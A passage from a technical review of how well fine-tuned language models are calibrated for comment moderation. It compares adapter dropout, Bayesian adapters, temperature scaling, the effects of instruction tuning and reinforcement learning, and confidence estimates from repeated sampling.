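| 14 | 93.5 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

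In models with 1.7 billion or more weights, ten passes of adapter dropout gave the same ECE, to three decimal places, as one pass. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE at every model size except the smallest.

As with the different sizes of BERT, larger models were better calibrated because they made fewer mistakes. If each model was overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was 96% for the smallest and 99% for the largest. The largest model was almost as confident on its mistakes as on its correct answers, so a moderator would be wrong to read its low ECE as a sign of caution.

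Samplawski and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using the 8-billion-parameter model on Winogrande. With 160 training examples, where dropout ought to help most, ECE was 0.264 for one pass and 0.261 for adapter dropout, compared with 0.126 for BLoB and 0.132 for temperature scaling. With 10,234 examples, one pass and adapter dropout both had an ECE of 0.053, and the other methods were close to that.

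Two features of this experiment complicate the comparison. Every model trained on 20,000 examples, counting repeats, which meant about 125 passes through the 160-example training set but only about two through the 10,234-example set. That repetition probably caused some of the overconfidence with the small set, and stopping training earlier might have reduced it. Temperature scaling also used 30,164 labelled validation examples, which nobody with only 160 training examples would have. The 80/20 split in the 2023 study is a fairer test, and temperature scaling did well there too.

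Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error when the test questions differed from those used to fit the temperature. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on OpenBookQA and tested it on five subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where it answered only 40% correctly. Average ECE was 0.306 for one pass, 0.294 for adapter dropout, 0.260 for the ensemble, 0.142 for temperature scaling and 0.137 for BLoB. Even the lowest of these errors, about 14 percentage points, is too large for a fixed confidence threshold to be reliable.

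Adapter dropout did better at choosing examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues trained a model to match a plotted curve to one of four equations, repeatedly adding the ten examples with the highest mutual information to the training set. Adapter dropout performed about as well as BLoB, and both led to a better negative log-likelihood than choosing by the entropy of a single pass.

All these studies use multiple-choice questions, where the meaning of a label such as "A" changes with each question, unlike the fixed labels in most text classification, such as "toxic". Fine-tuning also improves the models little on some of these datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A moderation model usually has more to learn from its training data, so its adapter may change more and its predictions may vary more between dropout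 passes.

### Bayesian adapters

Adapters have few weights, which makes more careful Bayesian methods practical. Yang and colleagues proposed Laplace-LoRA, which starts from an ordinary trained adapter and places a normal distribution around its weights. The distribution is narrower in directions where a small change to the weights would raise the training loss more. BLoB instead learns a mean and a variance for every number in $A$ during fine-tuning, and averages the predictions from several random draws of those numbers.

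Zhang, Ren and colleagues developed a method closer to dropout. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simple components, one for each column $b_j$ of $B$ and row $a_j$ of $A$, and the method switches each component on or off at random:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} m_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_j)$$

It learns the probabilities $\pi_j$ from the data, much as Gal and colleagues did with dropout rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE was 0.041 on familiar data and 0.100 under shift, compared with 0.112 and 0.217 for ordinary adapter dropout. Learning the probabilities matters, because switching off a fixed number of components at random did worse, even with the best number for each dataset.

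Nearly half of BLoB's improvement in average ECE on familiar data came from the way it trains the adapter rather than from sampling. Wang and colleagues tested BLoB with a single pass that used only the mean weights, and ECE was 0.121, compared with 0.181 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.051 for BLoB with ten draws. The single pass was also slightly more accurate than the ten draws, at 78.7% against 77.6%.

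Zhang, Ren and colleagues found that ten draws took about ten times as long as one ordinary pass with BLoB and six to eight times as long with their own method. Laplace-LoRA has given inconsistent results. In the original study, its average ECE was slightly lower than that of temperature scaling, 0.048 against 0.064. But when Samplawski and colleagues used it on ARC-Challenge with the 8-billion-weight model, ECE was 0.429, far worse than the 0.079 of a single pass. Accuracy was 88%, so the error must come mainly from too little confidence.

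Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier is probably better off collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature. They think the case for Bayesian adapters is strongest when the base model contains little information about the subject and training data are scarce.

These comparisons mostly measure calibration rather than ranking. The Brier score partly reflects ranking, since it also rewards separating right from wrong predictions. With 160 Winogrande examples, the Brier score (not divided by the number of classes) was 0.537 for one pass, 0.534 for adapter dropout, 0.413 for temperature scaling and 0.390 for BLoB. BLoB's small lead over temperature scaling doesn't show that it ranks errors better, because it was also two points more accurate.

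### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

An engineer who doesn't fine-tune a model still has to consider how its developer trained it. After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on examples of instructions and good answers, and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks before these steps and less well calibrated afterwards, even when their accuracy improves.

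*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The total increase in ECE, almost 16 points, is about as large as the miscalibration that ordinary fine-tuning left in Llama 2.

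*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also found higher ECE after instruction tuning in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label, so confidence hardly varied from question to question. For a moderator, this is worse than uniform overconfidence, because if almost every comment has a confidence near 1, the moderator can't easily use it to decide which to review first. ECE was higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on MMLU.

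Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect such extreme probabilities. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic, and the model answers "toxic" with probability $p$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

If a label is correct 60% of the time and the model chooses it with probability $p$, the expected reward for correct answers is highest at $p=1$, whereas the expected log loss used in pretraining is lowest at $p=0.6$. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when the right label is unclear, although developers often limit how far this training can move the model from its starting point. The comparisons of base and tuned models do not show how much of the damage to calibration comes from this step, because the tuned versions may have gone through another kind of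 tuning as well.

Reinforcement learning with a different reward can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) based the reward on the model's own token probabilities, and calibration improved on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy, without a loss of accuracy.

Supervised instruction tuning alone can cause overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found this on MMLU with several instruction datasets. It proposes that this happens because the test questions differ from the tuning examples and because fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less varied. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), label smoothing during tuning lowered ECE for every combination of model and dataset, with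 little loss of accuracy. Label smoothing also improved BERT's calibration under distribution shift, but worsened it on familiar data.

Most users cannot change how a developer trained a model, but anyone who can see the label-token probabilities can fit a temperature on labelled examples from their own task.

### Repeated sampling of answers

When a provider hides the probabilities, users can estimate confidence by repeating the question. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* describes how to do this for classification. The program sends the same text $n$ times, has the model sample its tokens according to their probabilities, and uses the agreement among the answers as the confidence.

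This resembles dropout entropy, which also counts votes, but MC dropout changes the network in every pass, while repeated sampling keeps the same weights and draws different words. Samplawski and colleagues likewise note that methods based only on a model's outputs cannot probe the uncertainty in its weights. If a model has wrongly learned that a new slur is harmless, all ten answers may be "acceptable".

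If the model answers with a label straight away, repeated sampling only estimates the label-token probability. If that probability is 0.8 for "toxic", the share of "toxic" answers will average 0.8, with a standard error of 0.13 for ten answers. Reading the probability directly would give the exact value. Ten answers also separate confident predictions poorly. They will all agree 90% of the time when the probability is 0.99, and still 35% of the time when it is 0.90, so many comments that should rank differently in the queue will tie. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so all the answers agree whatever the probabilities are.

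Sampling can add information when the model writes out its reasoning $r$ before it gives the label $y$. The probability of a label is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

A single run shows only the last factor, for one piece of reasoning. Once the model has written that a comment is a threat, the token for "toxic" may have a probability of 0.99 because it repeats that conclusion. If three runs out of ten reach the opposite conclusion, the share of votes for "toxic" is 0.7, which is a better guide to the model's uncertainty. Getting this estimate requires the model to write out its reasoning ten times.

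Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but studies disagree on how this compares with other confidence estimates. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. None of these findings directly compares repeated sampling with label-token probabilities on a fixed set of classes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the choice of measurement can change whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better, even for identical answers. A site that plans to use either should therefore test both on its own labelled comments.
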